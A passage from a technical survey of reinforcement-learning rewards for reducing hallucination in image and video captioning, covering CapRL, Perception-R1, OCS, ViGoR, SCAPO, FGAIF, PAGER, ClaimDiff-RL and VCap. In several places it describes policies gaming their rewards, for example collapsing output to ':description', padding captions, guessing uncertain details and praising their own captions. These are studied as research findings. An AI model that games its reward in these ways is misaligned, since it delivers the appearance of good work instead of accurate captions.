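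| Version | MMVU | VideoHallucer | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caption | 62.6 | 47.6 | 85.2 |
| Caption without its own reward | 63.3 | 48.6 | 86.6 |
| Caption with its own reward | 65.6 | 50.8 | 88.7 |

Writing a caption helped a little, and rewarding it added another 2.1 to 2.3 points on each benchmark. This is decent evidence that the reward does more than change the format. Some of the full method's improvement over plain GRPO also comes from a loss term meant to stop training examples from interfering with one another. Removing that term lowered scores by 1.8 to 2.5 points.

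The caption reward can miss errors that don't affect the answer. If the question is how many people are sitting at a table, a caption with the right number earns the full reward even if it also mentions a clock that isn't there. The policy also sees the question while it writes the caption, so it could work out the answer first and put it in the caption. The caption reward would then only repeat the accuracy reward. In Visionary-R1, the model that answers from the caption is part of the policy itself, which might in principle make it easier for training to produce captions that lead to the right answer but describe the image badly. Xia and colleagues give the caption reward a weight of only 0.1, which limits both its benefits and the incentive to exploit it.

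### Questions the policy can't see

CapRL closes part of this gap by withholding the questions. The policy receives an image and an instruction to describe it. The text-only model then answers $N$ multiple-choice questions, drawn at random from those written for that image, and the reward for a caption $c$ is the share it gets right:

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer}(c, q_k) = a_k\big]$$

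The options appear in a new random order each time, because language models tend to favour certain positions. The policy doesn't see the questions, so it has to describe the image broadly. In a test with 20,000 images, training with one question per image raised the average score from 40.6 to 48.0, and training with three raised it to 48.5.

Xing and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to generate the questions and answers. They then kept a question only if the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the larger model's answer with the image and a different one without it. This removes questions that can be answered from general knowledge, but an error that both models make can pass the filter and become ground truth.

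Xing and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-3B both to filter the questions and as the model they trained. The training set therefore contains only questions that this model, when asked directly, had already answered the same way as the larger model. As a result, the reward mostly teaches the model to write down what it can already recognize in an image and does little to improve its perception.

Results in *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that extends the method to video, fit this reading. On a separate benchmark, training raised coverage, the share of the image's contents that a caption mentions, from 59.3 to 73.7, above the 72B model's 69.7. Factuality, which measures how much of the caption is true, rose only from 79.3 to 80.5 and stayed below the 72B model's 83.8.

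The scoring rule also encourages guessing. Suppose a question about the colour of a frisbee has four options. If the caption doesn't mention the colour, the text-only model has to guess and is right about 25% of the time. If the policy is 40% sure that the frisbee is red, writing "a red frisbee" raises the expected reward from 0.25 to 0.40, even though the statement is more likely to be false than true. False details that no question covers don't lower the reward. This kind of reward is much better at getting a model to say more than at getting it to leave out what it doesn't know.

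It was still much harder to exploit than a judge's opinion. Xing and colleagues trained the same 3B model with two vision-language models as judges of caption quality. One judge preferred short captions, and the policy's output shrank until it consisted of nothing but ":description". The other preferred long captions, and the policy filled them with material irrelevant to the image. When a text-only model answered benchmark questions from the resulting captions, the averages were:

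| Caption model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 39.9 |
| Trained with the judge that preferred short captions | 38.4 |
| Trained with the judge that preferred long captions | 42.5 |
| Trained with CapRL | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 48.3 |

This test resembles CapRL's own reward, which gives CapRL an advantage, but the collapse to a single word needs no benchmark to confirm it.

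Padding a caption can also raise its CapRL reward, since a longer caption is more likely to contain whatever the questions ask about. Yang and colleagues added a length term that is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls linearly to 0 at 3,072. Fact-RLHF's length term penalizes a description from its first token, whereas the newer term affects only extremely long captions.

### Checking the reasoning against a list of facts

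Perception-R1 checks the visual claims that a solution needs. Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Geometry3K training problems and kept the 1,442 solutions with the right final answer. A text-only model then extracted the visual facts from each solution, such as "GE = 10" or that two lines are perpendicular. The team examined 100 of these sets of facts by hand and found minor errors in four.

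During training, a judging model with no access to the image goes through the $m$ facts for a problem and decides whether the policy's response reflects each one. The perception reward is the fraction it finds:

$$r_v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} o_j, \qquad o_j \in \{0,1\}$$

The total reward adds this, with weight $\gamma$, to the format and accuracy rewards. It also penalizes repetition, because the policy began to repeat itself once $r_v$ was added.

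Weights $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.9 on the perception reward $r_v$ gave similar results because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group. When every response in a group has the same correctness, format and repetition scores, only $\gamma r_v$ varies, so the division cancels $\gamma$. Even a small perception reward then determines which responses the policy learns from.

Adding the perception reward raised the average over eight benchmarks from 51.7 to 53.0. On the 50 MathVista problems, the model's perception was correct in 30 cases, compared with 22 for the untrained model and 24 after answer-only training. The improvement over the untrained model is statistically significant (p = 0.04). Xiao and colleagues don't report a direct test against answer-only training, which would isolate the effect of the added facts.

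They also tried Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger vision-language model, as the reward model in place of the fact list. The average was 51.0, which they attribute to reward hacking.

Like CapRL's reward, the perception reward measures coverage. A response that states every listed fact gets full marks even if it also describes a triangle that doesn't exist, unless the error leads to a wrong answer. A correct list makes the reward reliable only if the judging model applies it properly. With a 7B judging model, the perception reward rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, while the policy's score on MathVerse ended at 46.1, below the 47.4 it had before training.

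## Object lists and detectors as evidence for the reward

A reward that compares lists of objects doesn't need a judging model like the one in Perception-R1. A program extracts the objects that an answer names, checks each one against a list of objects known to be in the image, and computes a score from the matches. The known objects come either from people who labelled the image or from a detector, a vision model that finds objects and marks where they are. Persuasive wording has little effect on this score because it doesn't change which objects the answer names.

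### Matching words to objects

Most of these rewards build on CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), a metric for testing captions. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for the 80 object classes labelled in COCO. CHAIR splits a caption into words, makes plurals singular and maps synonyms to classes, so that "player" counts as a person. It also has a rule for compounds, so that "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog.

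CHAIR's object list for each image combines COCO's labels with the objects that its human captions mention. COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, although people call both of them tables. Captions leave out many objects that the labellers marked. When Rohrbach and colleagues used only one of the two sources, CHAIR counted more correct mentions of objects as hallucinations.

Let $\hat O$ be the set of objects that the caption names and $O$ the set in the image. The share of named objects that are hallucinated is

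$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{|\hat O \setminus O|}{|\hat O|}$$

A companion measure, $\text{CHAIR}_s$, is the share of captions that contain at least one hallucinated object. In one example, a model captioned a photograph "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. The caption names a person, a phone and a bench, so its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/3. It scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, while a caption that mentioned just the woman and the phone scored 0.54.

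CIDEr was also a common reward at the time, and training on it often made hallucination worse. For the captioning model TopDown, reinforcement learning raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2, while the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

### The reward for naming fewer objects

Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, turned CHAIR itself into a reward. The simplest version is $1 - \text{CHAIR}_i$, which is the precision of the caption, the share of named objects that are really there. A policy can score well on precision by naming one safe object and stopping. The team therefore proposed the Object Consistency Score (OCS), which combines precision with coverage in the same way as the F1 score used in statistics:

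$$\text{Pre} = \frac{|\hat O \cap O|}{|\hat O|}, \qquad \text{Rec} = \frac{|\hat O \cap O|}{|O|}, \qquad \text{OCS} = \frac{2\,\text{Pre}\,\text{Rec}}{\text{Pre}+\text{Rec}} = \frac{2\,|\hat O \cap O|}{|\hat O| + |O|}$$

Suppose the objects listed for the photograph of the woman are a person, a phone, a handbag and a car. Some possible captions would score as follows.

| Objects the caption names | Precision | Coverage | OCS |
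|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Person, phone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Person, phone, bench | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Person, phone, handbag | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

A reward based only on precision gives the caption "a woman" the maximum score, so the policy gains nothing by also mentioning the phone. OCS rewards each correct addition and still penalizes mentioning the bench, which is not in the image.

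Nguyen and colleagues compared the two rewards by training InstructBLIP, a vision-language model from 2023, with PPO on COCO images. They took the object lists from COCO's annotations. They froze the model's weights and trained only 20 vectors placed before the instruction.

| Reward | Precision | Coverage | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 72.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% |
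| Precision only | 93.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| OCS | 93.2% | 70.2% | 17.8% |

The policy trained with the precision-only reward stopped mentioning most of what was in the images, and its precision was only half a point higher than the OCS policy's.

The two rewards lead to such different behaviour because they set different thresholds for mentioning an object. Suppose the policy could add one more object, to which it assigns a probability $p$ of being present. Adding it raises the expected precision only if $p$ is higher than the caption's current precision. At 93% precision, the policy does better to leave out any object with a probability below 93%, and each omission tends to raise the threshold for the next object. Adding the object raises the expected OCS if $p$ is more than half the current OCS (treating the number of objects in the image as known). The OCS-trained policy's precision and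 coverage correspond to an OCS of about 0.80, so the threshold is about 40%. Like CapRL's reward, OCS therefore fixes the omission problem by encouraging guesses, including some that are more likely to be false than true.

Training with OCS also shortened the average caption from 110 tokens to 81. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the loss of redundant and hallucinated details. Coverage of the 80 classes stayed steady, which supports this explanation for those classes, but true details outside them could have disappeared without affecting any of these figures. Length alone has a strong effect on hallucination. Untrained InstructBLIP named a hallucinated object in 60.9% of captions when asked for a detailed caption and in 3.1% when asked for a short one.

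### Replacing the annotations with a detector

Few images have annotations like COCO's, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the training with object lists from two detectors, YOLOv8x and YOLOv11x. They kept detections with a confidence above 0.7.

| Source of the object list | Captions with a hallucinated object | Hallucinated share of named objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 59.1% | 25.8% |
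| YOLOv8x | 25.5% | 7.8% |
| YOLOv11x | 22.3% | 7.8% |
| COCO annotations | 17.8% | 6.8% |

(The untrained figure is 59.1% here and 60.9% above. The two values match the paper's results for two differently worded requests for a detailed caption.)

The two detectors achieved 81% and 89% of the reduction obtained with annotations, which is encouraging for images without labels. But the test conditions favoured them, because both had been trained on COCO and recognise the same 80 classes that the test counts. The paper also does not report coverage for the policies trained with detectors, so some of their improvement could come from naming fewer objects.

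Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a more accurate detector leads directly to less hallucination, but their evidence is weak. YOLOv11x is only slightly more accurate than YOLOv8x (54.7 against 53.9 on the standard detection measure), and the two policies hallucinated the same share of named objects. Each result also comes from a single training run, and two runs with the same detector might differ as much as these two policies did.

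An open-vocabulary detector removes the limit of 80 classes. In *ViGoR*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) used one, Grounding DINO, to improve LLaVA. They took 25,574 images from ADE20K, a dataset of complex scenes, without using its annotations. LLaVA wrote five descriptions of each image. NLTK, a language-processing toolkit, extracted the nouns, and Grounding DINO searched the image for each one with its default confidence threshold of 0.25. Each noun earned a positive score if the detector found it and a penalty if it didn't.

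ViGoR combines these scores with human feedback. Fifteen annotators checked 15,440 descriptions sentence by sentence and marked the type of each error, such as an invented object, a wrong attribute or a wrong relation. The team trained a copy of LLaVA on these annotations to judge new sentences. They then scaled the penalties from the detector and from this reward model by their variances, added them, and kept the description with the lowest total penalty, using positive scores only to break ties.

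The team then deleted every sentence in the winning description that mentioned an object the detector had not found. In the paper's example, a description mentions a black Dodge Charger parked on a brick road and then says that a person is walking in front of the car. If the detector finds no person, the second sentence is deleted. After these deletions, the team fine-tuned LLaVA on the edited descriptions. ViGoR thus uses best-of-five selection followed by supervised fine-tuning, without PPO or GRPO.

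To test the detector and human feedback separately, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4V rank descriptions of 300 COCO images by four models, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The average ranks over seven criteria were 2.24 with only the detector, 2.55 with only human feedback and 1.97 with both. If there were no ties, that leaves about 3.24 for the original LLaVA.

The detector-only model ranked better than the model trained on human feedback alone, with the largest gap in level of detail (2.06 against 2.96). It also ranked better on the accuracy of attributes such as colour, even though Grounding DINO did not check them. Its ranks were between 2.25 and 2.30 on every criterion except level of detail. GPT-4V probably favoured some descriptions overall, whatever the criterion, so the ranks are weak evidence about which errors each source of feedback removed.

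Searching an image for the nouns in an answer can show that a named object is missing from the image. Unlike a list of everything in the image, it can't show that the answer has left something out, so it measures precision but not coverage. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on such a score could learn to name very little. ViGoR limits this risk because it selects only once, from descriptions that the original LLaVA wrote. However, its deletion step shortens the descriptions further and removes any true claims that share a sentence with an undetected noun.

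### What errors in the list do to the reward

Suppose a detector misses the handbag in the photograph of the woman. A caption that correctly names the person, the phone and the handbag now gets an OCS of 0.67, and leaving out the handbag raises it to 0.80. Suppose instead that the detector finds all four objects and also reports a bench that isn't there. A caption naming the person and the phone gets 0.57, and adding the bench raises it to 0.75.

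Raising the detector's confidence threshold keeps more false objects off the list but also leaves out more real ones. Random errors mostly add noise to training, but a policy can learn from systematic ones. If a detector regularly misses small objects, the reward trains the policy not to mention them.

Human labels have such patterns too. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) finds that most label errors in Pascal VOC, another detection dataset, are objects that nobody annotated, and that a substantial portion involve small objects. A missed object affects a reward based on sets only if the annotators labelled no other object of the same class in the image, because a set lists each class once.

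*RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) measured the kind of label error that matters here, which is being wrong about whether a class is present in an image. Two people re-examined 500 COCO images used in the POPE benchmark. Of the objects labeled present in COCO, 9.3% were absent and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Annotators had labeled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Of the objects treated as absent in POPE, 1.7% were present and 4.3% were ambiguous. Annotators had missed people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player and a strip of carrot in coleslaw.

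Labels marking an object as absent were wrong more often for the objects that a policy is most likely to guess. Neuhaus and Hein found that 2.2% of these labels were wrong and 7.3% ambiguous for objects that often appear alongside the things in the picture, compared with 0.3% and 1.3% for randomly chosen objects.

Vision-language models also make some of the same mistakes as the annotators. On POPE's random questions, the original labels show 24 cases in which Ovis2-4B said an absent object was present, and the corrected labels show 49. About half of its false claims were therefore correct under the original labels, and a reward based on those labels would have reinforced them.

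One remedy is to check each object with two detectors and ignore the objects on which they disagree. SENTINEL, the method in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), does this with two open-vocabulary detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World. It treats an object as real if both detectors find it and as hallucinated if neither does. If each detector independently missed 10% of the objects present, both would miss the same object only 1% of the time. The real benefit is smaller because tiny or half-hidden objects are hard for both detectors to find.

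SENTINEL uses the verdicts to pair hallucinated sentences with accurate ones, then trains on the pairs with a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. Peng and colleagues found the cross-check more effective than a single detector. At best, their method cut hallucinations by about 92% on Object HalBench and 65% on AMBER, two tests for invented objects.

### Labelling absence as well as presence

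COCO's annotators checked for all 80 classes in each image, so for those classes a missing label usually means a missing object. For anything else, such as a shirt or a jacket, the labels offer no evidence either way. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that when Qwen2.5-VL-7B described training images, the COCO labels could verify an average of 2.73 objects per response.

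The team built a denser set of labels called DOPA (Dense Object Presence and Absence) for 5,000 COCO images, which raised the figure to 5.13. They collected the objects that the model tended to mention, had GPT-5.5 group them, and reduced the result by hand to 160 labels with 894 aliases. Qwen3.6-27B, a larger vision-language model, then judged whether each of the 160 objects was clearly visible in each image, producing 800,000 judgments. The team instructed it not to infer an object from context. The average image contains 10.75 of the labelled objects.

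For each label, the team checked 30 random images by hand. If they found errors, they rewrote the prompt, labelled the images again and checked another 30, until a sample had none. A clean sample of 30 is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. And 76 of the labels apply to fewer than 100 of the 5,000 images, so a random 30 would usually include one positive case or none. The judge and the policy are both Qwen models, so they may share some mistakes.

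Fact-RLHF and GRPO both give the true and false words in a response the same score, and dense labels don't solve this problem. If each named object has a 5% chance of being wrong, a response that names five objects has a 23% chance of containing an error, and one that names ten has a 40% chance. A penalty on the whole response therefore falls more often on responses that name more objects.

Long and colleagues therefore score each subsentence separately, in a method called SCAPO (Subsentence-level Credit Assignment for on-Policy Optimization). With their settings, the reward for a subsentence is

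$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if it names any absent object} \\ +1 & \text{if it names a present object for the first time, and no absent one} \\ 0 & \text{if it only repeats present objects} \\ -0.1 & \text{if it names no object in the vocabulary} \end{cases}$$

For example, a model might write "A woman talks on a cell phone, a bench stands behind her, and the mood is relaxed" about an image with no bench. The three parts would receive rewards of +1, −1 and −0.1. SCAPO gives each token the reward of its part and doesn't compare the response with others in a group.

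The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SCAPO, with GRPO and with two GRPO variants, all on the DOPA labels. Their Caption Score uses the same formula as OCS but counts objects over the whole test set.

| Training | Caption Score on COCO | Caption Score on AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 76.5 |
| GRPO | 66.5 | 69.9 |
| DAPO (GRPO variant) | 51.8 | 61.1 |
| Dr. GRPO (GRPO variant) | 65.1 | 68.3 |
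| SCAPO | 79.6 | 82.8 |

Good labels evidently weren't enough, since every method that scored whole responses performed worse than the untrained model. Those methods mostly trained the model to include less information. In a separate test with detailed descriptions, the untrained model's responses contained an average of 41.6 facts, compared with 31.7 for GRPO and 24.3 for DAPO. SCAPO kept the number roughly unchanged.

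Rewarding the whole response for its Caption Score didn't solve the problem either. Coverage rose, but so did the hallucination rate, to 17%. OCS also rewards the whole response, yet it succeeded on InstructBLIP, perhaps because the two models had different starting points. InstructBLIP began with 72.9% precision and 71.3% coverage, so it had many invented objects to remove. Qwen2.5-VL began with 84.9% precision and 64.3% coverage on COCO, so it had more to gain by adding objects, and an F1-style reward favours adding even fairly doubtful ones.

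To isolate the effect of the labels, Long and colleagues also ran SCAPO with COCO's own annotations.

| Labels used in SCAPO's reward | Hallucination rate, DOPA labels | Coverage, DOPA labels | Hallucination rate, AMBER | Coverage, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 11.8% | 50.5% | 4.9% | 64.0% |
| COCO | 11.6% | 52.0% | 4.6% | 66.1% |
| DOPA | 9.4% | 69.6% | 4.8% | 73.2% |

Denser labels mainly let the policy mention more true things. On AMBER, the fairer test because its labels are independent of both training sets, the denser labels raised coverage by 7.1 points over COCO's labels but did not lower the hallucination rate. On MMHal-Bench, the DOPA version hallucinated in 33.3% of responses and the COCO version in 34.4%, a difference of one response out of 96.

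SCAPO's scoring rule treats a subsentence whose only object is outside the 160 labels as having no object, so it deducts 0.1 whether the object is real or invented. If "lighthouse" isn't among the labels, the penalty for inventing one is a tenth of the penalty for inventing a bench. A second new object in the same subsentence can't increase the reward but can change it from +1 to −1, so the rule favours subsentences with one object each.

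Separate scoring also does not account for the effect of one error on the next. Peng and colleagues found that removing invented objects from a description's second sentence made further inventions less likely in later sentences. SCAPO penalises each later invention where it occurs, but assigns none of that penalty to the earlier sentence that may have caused it.

### Attributes, relations and layout

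An object list can confirm that there is a bench, but not that the bench is green, that the woman is sitting on it or that it stands to the left of the car. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the untrained model described a pair of zebras playfully fighting in the grass. After training, it described several zebras, some standing on top of each other and others running around. The captions disagree about how many zebras there are and what they are doing, but zebra is the only one of the 80 classes that either mentions, so they would get the same OCS. The team suggests extending the score to pairs such as an object and its colour, or to triplets such as "woman, sitting on, bench", if a program can extract them reliably.

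ViGoR relies on human feedback for attributes and relations. *FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) gets all its feedback from other models, with no annotations and no detector. ChatGPT breaks each part of a response into small factual claims about whether objects exist, what attributes they have and how they relate. LLaVA 1.5 then judges whether each claim matches the image. FGAIF trains three reward models on these judgments, one for each kind of claim, and uses them to score every subsentence during PPO.

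FGAIF's reward models receive no privileged context, and LLaVA 1.5, the checker, has only the image as evidence. Jing and Du argue that a model is less likely to hallucinate when it gives a short verdict than when it writes a description. That is plausible, but the checker is closely related to the LLaVA policy and could misperceive the same things.

They removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

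| Version | $\text{CHAIR}_i$ | Hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All three reward models | 3.9 | 36% |
| Without the object model | 4.7 | 56% |
| Without the attribute model | 4.1 | 45% |
| Without the relation model | 4.2 | 44% |
| One general reward model instead | 4.7 | 60% |
| No reinforcement learning | 4.8 | 67% |

Removing the attribute or relation model barely changed $\text{CHAIR}_i$, which can't detect attribute or relation errors, but raised the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench by 8 or 9 points. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, so differences of that size could be due to chance. The 24-point gap between three detailed reward models and one general one is less likely to be, and it agrees with SCAPO's results on scoring small parts of a response.

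All three of FGAIF's reward models only penalise errors, so a policy could also improve its reward by making fewer claims. Jing and Du notice the same weakness in CHAIR as an evaluation metric. Two InstructBLIP models got the best CHAIR scores in their comparison, and they attribute this to the models' short answers.

A dense human caption can supply the attributes and relations that an object list lacks. PAGER, a method Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, uses such captions instead of object lists or detectors. A language model splits the human caption into separate claims about objects, visual details, interactions and the scene. Another model checks the policy's caption against each claim and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or missing. Supported claims add to the reward, contradicted ones subtract from it and missing ones leave it unchanged.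 Other terms reward supported details in the middle of the caption, where the team found the most hallucination, and penalise excessive length and vague sentences in the last quarter.

Training Qwen3-VL-4B this way raised the share of last-quarter sentences supported by the claims from 29.0% to 43.6% and lowered the share contradicted by them from 29.8% to 23.5%. This test works much like the reward, so it favours PAGER. On DCScore-F1, a separate measure of factual quality, PAGER scored 0.526 on one benchmark, compared with 0.507 for the untrained model and 0.552 for a model trained with CapRL.

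PAGER treats unmatched text differently from OCS, which counts any named object missing from its list as an error. When Hu and colleagues analyse a caption, they label a sentence "generic" if it neither supports nor contradicts any claim. That label covers filler, true details that the human caption left out, and invented details that don't conflict with it.

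## Checking an answer against an incomplete or faulty caption

How much a scorer should rely on a reference caption depends on how much the caption omits and how likely it is to be wrong. Even a dense caption describes only part of an image, and captions written by people or models sometimes contain errors.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Suppose a photograph shows a woman selling lemons at a market stall, with a bicycle against the wall behind her. The reference caption is "A woman sells limes at a market stall". An answer can contradict the caption where it is right, mention something it leaves out, such as the bicycle, or contradict it where it is wrong, such as by saying the fruit is lemons. The effect on the reward depends on how the scorer uses the caption.

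| Claim in the answer | Truth | Scorer treats silence as falsehood | Scorer ignores silence | Scorer also checks the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A man runs the stall" | False, and the caption contradicts it | Loses reward | Loses reward | Loses reward |
| "A bicycle leans on the wall" | True, but not in the caption | Loses reward | No effect | No loss, and in some methods a gain |
| "A dog sleeps under the table" | False, and not in the caption | Loses reward | No effect | Loses reward if the scorer notices |
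| "The fruit is lemons" | True, and the caption is wrong | Loses reward | Loses reward | No loss if the scorer can see the lemons |
| "The fruit is limes" | False, and the caption makes the same mistake | Gains reward | Gains reward | Loses reward if the scorer can see the lemons |

A scorer that checks the image can get every row right, but only if it can recognize the bicycle, the dog and the lemons without relying on the caption. This may fail, because the scorer was given a caption to make up for its poor image recognition.

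In a check by Hu and colleagues, dense human captions were usually right when they contradicted a generated sentence. Two volunteers compared 150 such sentences with the images. The sentence was wrong in 139 cases (92.7%), the sentence was right and the caption wrong in 3 (2.0%), and the other 8 were ambiguous.

The absence of a match in the reference is a much less reliable sign that a sentence is false. The volunteers also examined about 100 sentences that matched nothing in the reference, all from the last quarter of captions by the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B. They judged 88% of these to be filler, 8% correct and 4% false. A scorer that treated unmatched sentences as false would have penalised two correct sentences for every false one.

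Such scoring has distorted evaluations. *Describe Anything* (2025), which presents a model for describing selected parts of images and videos, reports a low score on one hallucination test. The GPT judge in that test had the reference caption but not the video. When the model correctly described a person's changing gestures and expression, the judge counted the description as hallucinated because the reference didn't mention them. *Re³Cap* (2026) uses a related comparison to improve captions. It retrieves sentences that fit the image and sentences that fit the caption, then treats content found only in the second set as hallucinated, which could easily mislabel a correct but unusual detail.

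Ignoring claims that the caption neither supports nor contradicts avoids penalizing true details it omits, but invented details, such as a dog that isn't in the image, also go unpenalized. The policy can still gain by guessing about details the reference does cover. In PAGER, the method of Hu and colleagues, a supported claim adds 1 and a contradicted one subtracts 0.5, before weighting by type of claim. Stating a detail the reference covers therefore raises the expected reward whenever the policy is more than one-third sure of it.

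Two video methods also separate errors from extras. *FLORA* (2026) trains a model to caption robot videos with the reward

$$r = \frac{2M}{R + M + F}$$

where $R$ is the weight of the facts a caption should cover, $M$ the weight of those it does cover, and $F$ a penalty for factual errors. The formula resembles OCS, but the denominator grows with errors and not with everything the reference fails to mention. The reference stays hidden from the captioning model. *RefCaptioner* (2026) rewards coverage of a list of key points and discounts incorrect content. It charges nothing extra for questions that a caption leaves unanswered, since the coverage term already reflects them.

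### Letting the image settle the disagreement

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) handles all three cases by using the reference caption only to find differences to check. A judge, Gemini 3 Pro, receives the image, the policy's caption and the reference. It lists the differences between the captions and uses the image to determine whether the policy's caption, the reference, both or neither is right on each one. It then assigns each error a severity from 1 to 3, with weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.6. Omitting a secondary fact has severity 2, and stating a falsehood has severity 3.

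Let $D$ be the number of differences, $E_A$ the weighted errors of the policy's caption and $E_B$ those of the reference. The method offers two rewards:

$$R_{\text{actor}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{1.6\,D}, \qquad R_{\text{rel}} = \frac12 - \frac12\cdot\frac{E_A - E_B}{1.6\,D}$$

Suppose the policy's caption of the market mentions the man, the bicycle, the dog and the lemons, which gives four differences from the reference. The policy is wrong about the man and the dog, so $E_A$ = 3.2. The reference omits the bicycle and misnames the fruit, so $E_B$ = 2.85. $R_{\text{actor}}$ is 0.50 and $R_{\text{rel}}$ is 0.47. Dropping the dog would raise $R_{\text{actor}}$ to 0.67, while dropping the bicycle would lower it to 0.33. The policy is now rewarded for adding a true detail and penalized for inventing one, provided that the judge lists both differences and interprets the image correctly.

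The severity weights control how cautious the policy becomes. Steeper weights led to fewer hallucinations but more missing facts. On 160 images with human references, the model trained with equal weights averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts per caption. These averages were 1.60 and 0.76 with the default weights, and 1.32 and 0.92 with steeper weights (1, 1.5 and 2).

The judge also treats hedging as an error where the image is clear. A separate penalty cuts the reward by about 10% for each hedge beyond one per 90 words. This stops a policy from using words like "possibly" to avoid being marked wrong, but it also lowers the reward when the policy hedges because it can't make out something that the judge can.

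A reference helps a judge find errors even when the judge has the image. In a test on the same 160 images, Gemini reported 1.52 hallucinations per caption with the human reference and 0.97 without it. The two instructions also differed in other ways, so the reference may not explain the whole gap. Three experts found only 87% of Gemini's individual verdicts correct, so some of the additional detections are probably mistakes. Still, a judge without a reference probably misses many errors in a long caption. *ClaimDiff-RL* acknowledges that a judge with a reference may be less likely to examine whatever the reference omits.

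### How VCap scores a caption

*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats the reference caption as a "witness" and the image as an "adjudicator". The caption may be incomplete or mistaken, so the final judgment on any point it raises is based on the image.

The reward model is a vision-language model that training leaves unchanged. It reads the image, the reference and the policy's caption in one pass and looks for two kinds of problem:

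- **Possible omissions**, which are facts in the reference that the policy's caption lacks. An omission counts only if the image supports the missing fact.
- **Possible false claims**, which are statements in the policy's caption that conflict with the reference. A conflict counts only if the image disagrees with the policy's caption.

In the market example, the reward model should penalise the man and accept the lemons. The bicycle and the dog don't conflict with the reference, which mentions nothing in their place. But the written instructions are broader than this two-part scheme. They tell the reward model to treat the image as the source of truth and to mark down objects that aren't there, so it could identify the dog as an error without using the reference.

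After listing the problems it has confirmed, the reward model gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality. The reward is

$$r = 0.05\,s_{\text{corr}} + 0.04\,s_{\text{comp}} + 0.01\,s_{\text{txt}}$$

so scores of 7, 8 and 9 give 0.35 + 0.32 + 0.09 = 0.76. The text-quality score covers fluency and repetition. It also penalises remarks such as "all elements have been described", with which a policy could try to talk up its own caption.

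These weights also set a threshold for guessing. If a false claim and an omission each lower the score by one point before weighting, stating a detail that the reference covers raises the expected reward when the policy's confidence in it exceeds 0.05/0.09, or 56%. That is stricter than PAGER's threshold of one-third, though a model that gives overall scores won't follow this arithmetic exactly.

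Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO, sampling eight captions per image for about 29,000 images from COCONut, a re-annotated extension of COCO. They froze the vision encoder, so any improvement had to come from better use of its existing features. For video, they added a second reward, with a weight of 0.1, for the description of one randomly chosen segment.

### The chance of catching a false claim

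Lu and colleagues analyse the reward by treating an image as a set of $N$ facts. The reference holds $m$ of them. The policy's caption makes $c$ true claims and $e$ false ones. Each false claim takes the place of one of the $N$ facts, as "limes" takes the place of "lemons". The probability that all the false claims avoid the facts in the reference is

$$P_{\text{corr}} = \prod_{j=0}^{e-1} \left(1 - \frac{m}{N-j}\right)$$

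and the probability that the caption's true claims include every fact in the reference is

$$P_{\text{comp}} = \prod_{i=0}^{m-1} \frac{c-i}{N-i}$$

Both come from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing items at random without putting them back. Take an image with 50 facts and a caption with 3 false claims. If the reference holds 5 facts, the false claims all escape with probability

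$$\frac{45}{50}\times\frac{44}{49}\times\frac{43}{48} \approx 0.72$$

so the reward model catches at least one about 28% of the time. The table shows how this changes with the size of the reference. Its last two columns assume that the caption also makes 40 true claims.

| Facts in the reference | Chance of catching at least one false claim | Average number caught | Average share of the reference covered | Chance of covering all of it |
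|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 0.3 | 80% | 31% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.6 | 80% | 8% |
| 20 | 79% | 1.2 | 80% | 0.3% |

If the reference lists five facts, a caption with three false claims has a 72% chance of getting the same correctness score as a caption with none. A model can still learn from such a reference, because the penalties add up over thousands of images, but it learns slowly. As the last column shows, a good caption would almost never pass the formula's pass-or-fail test for completeness against a long reference, so a score from 0 to 10 suits completeness better.

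$P_{\text{comp}}$ rises with every true claim once the caption is long enough to cover the reference, and $P_{\text{corr}}$ falls with every false one, whatever the value of $m$. Lu and colleagues therefore conclude that a weak reference should slow training without changing its goal, which is a caption that states every fact and nothing false. An objective that rewards imitation would instead limit captions to the quality of the reference.

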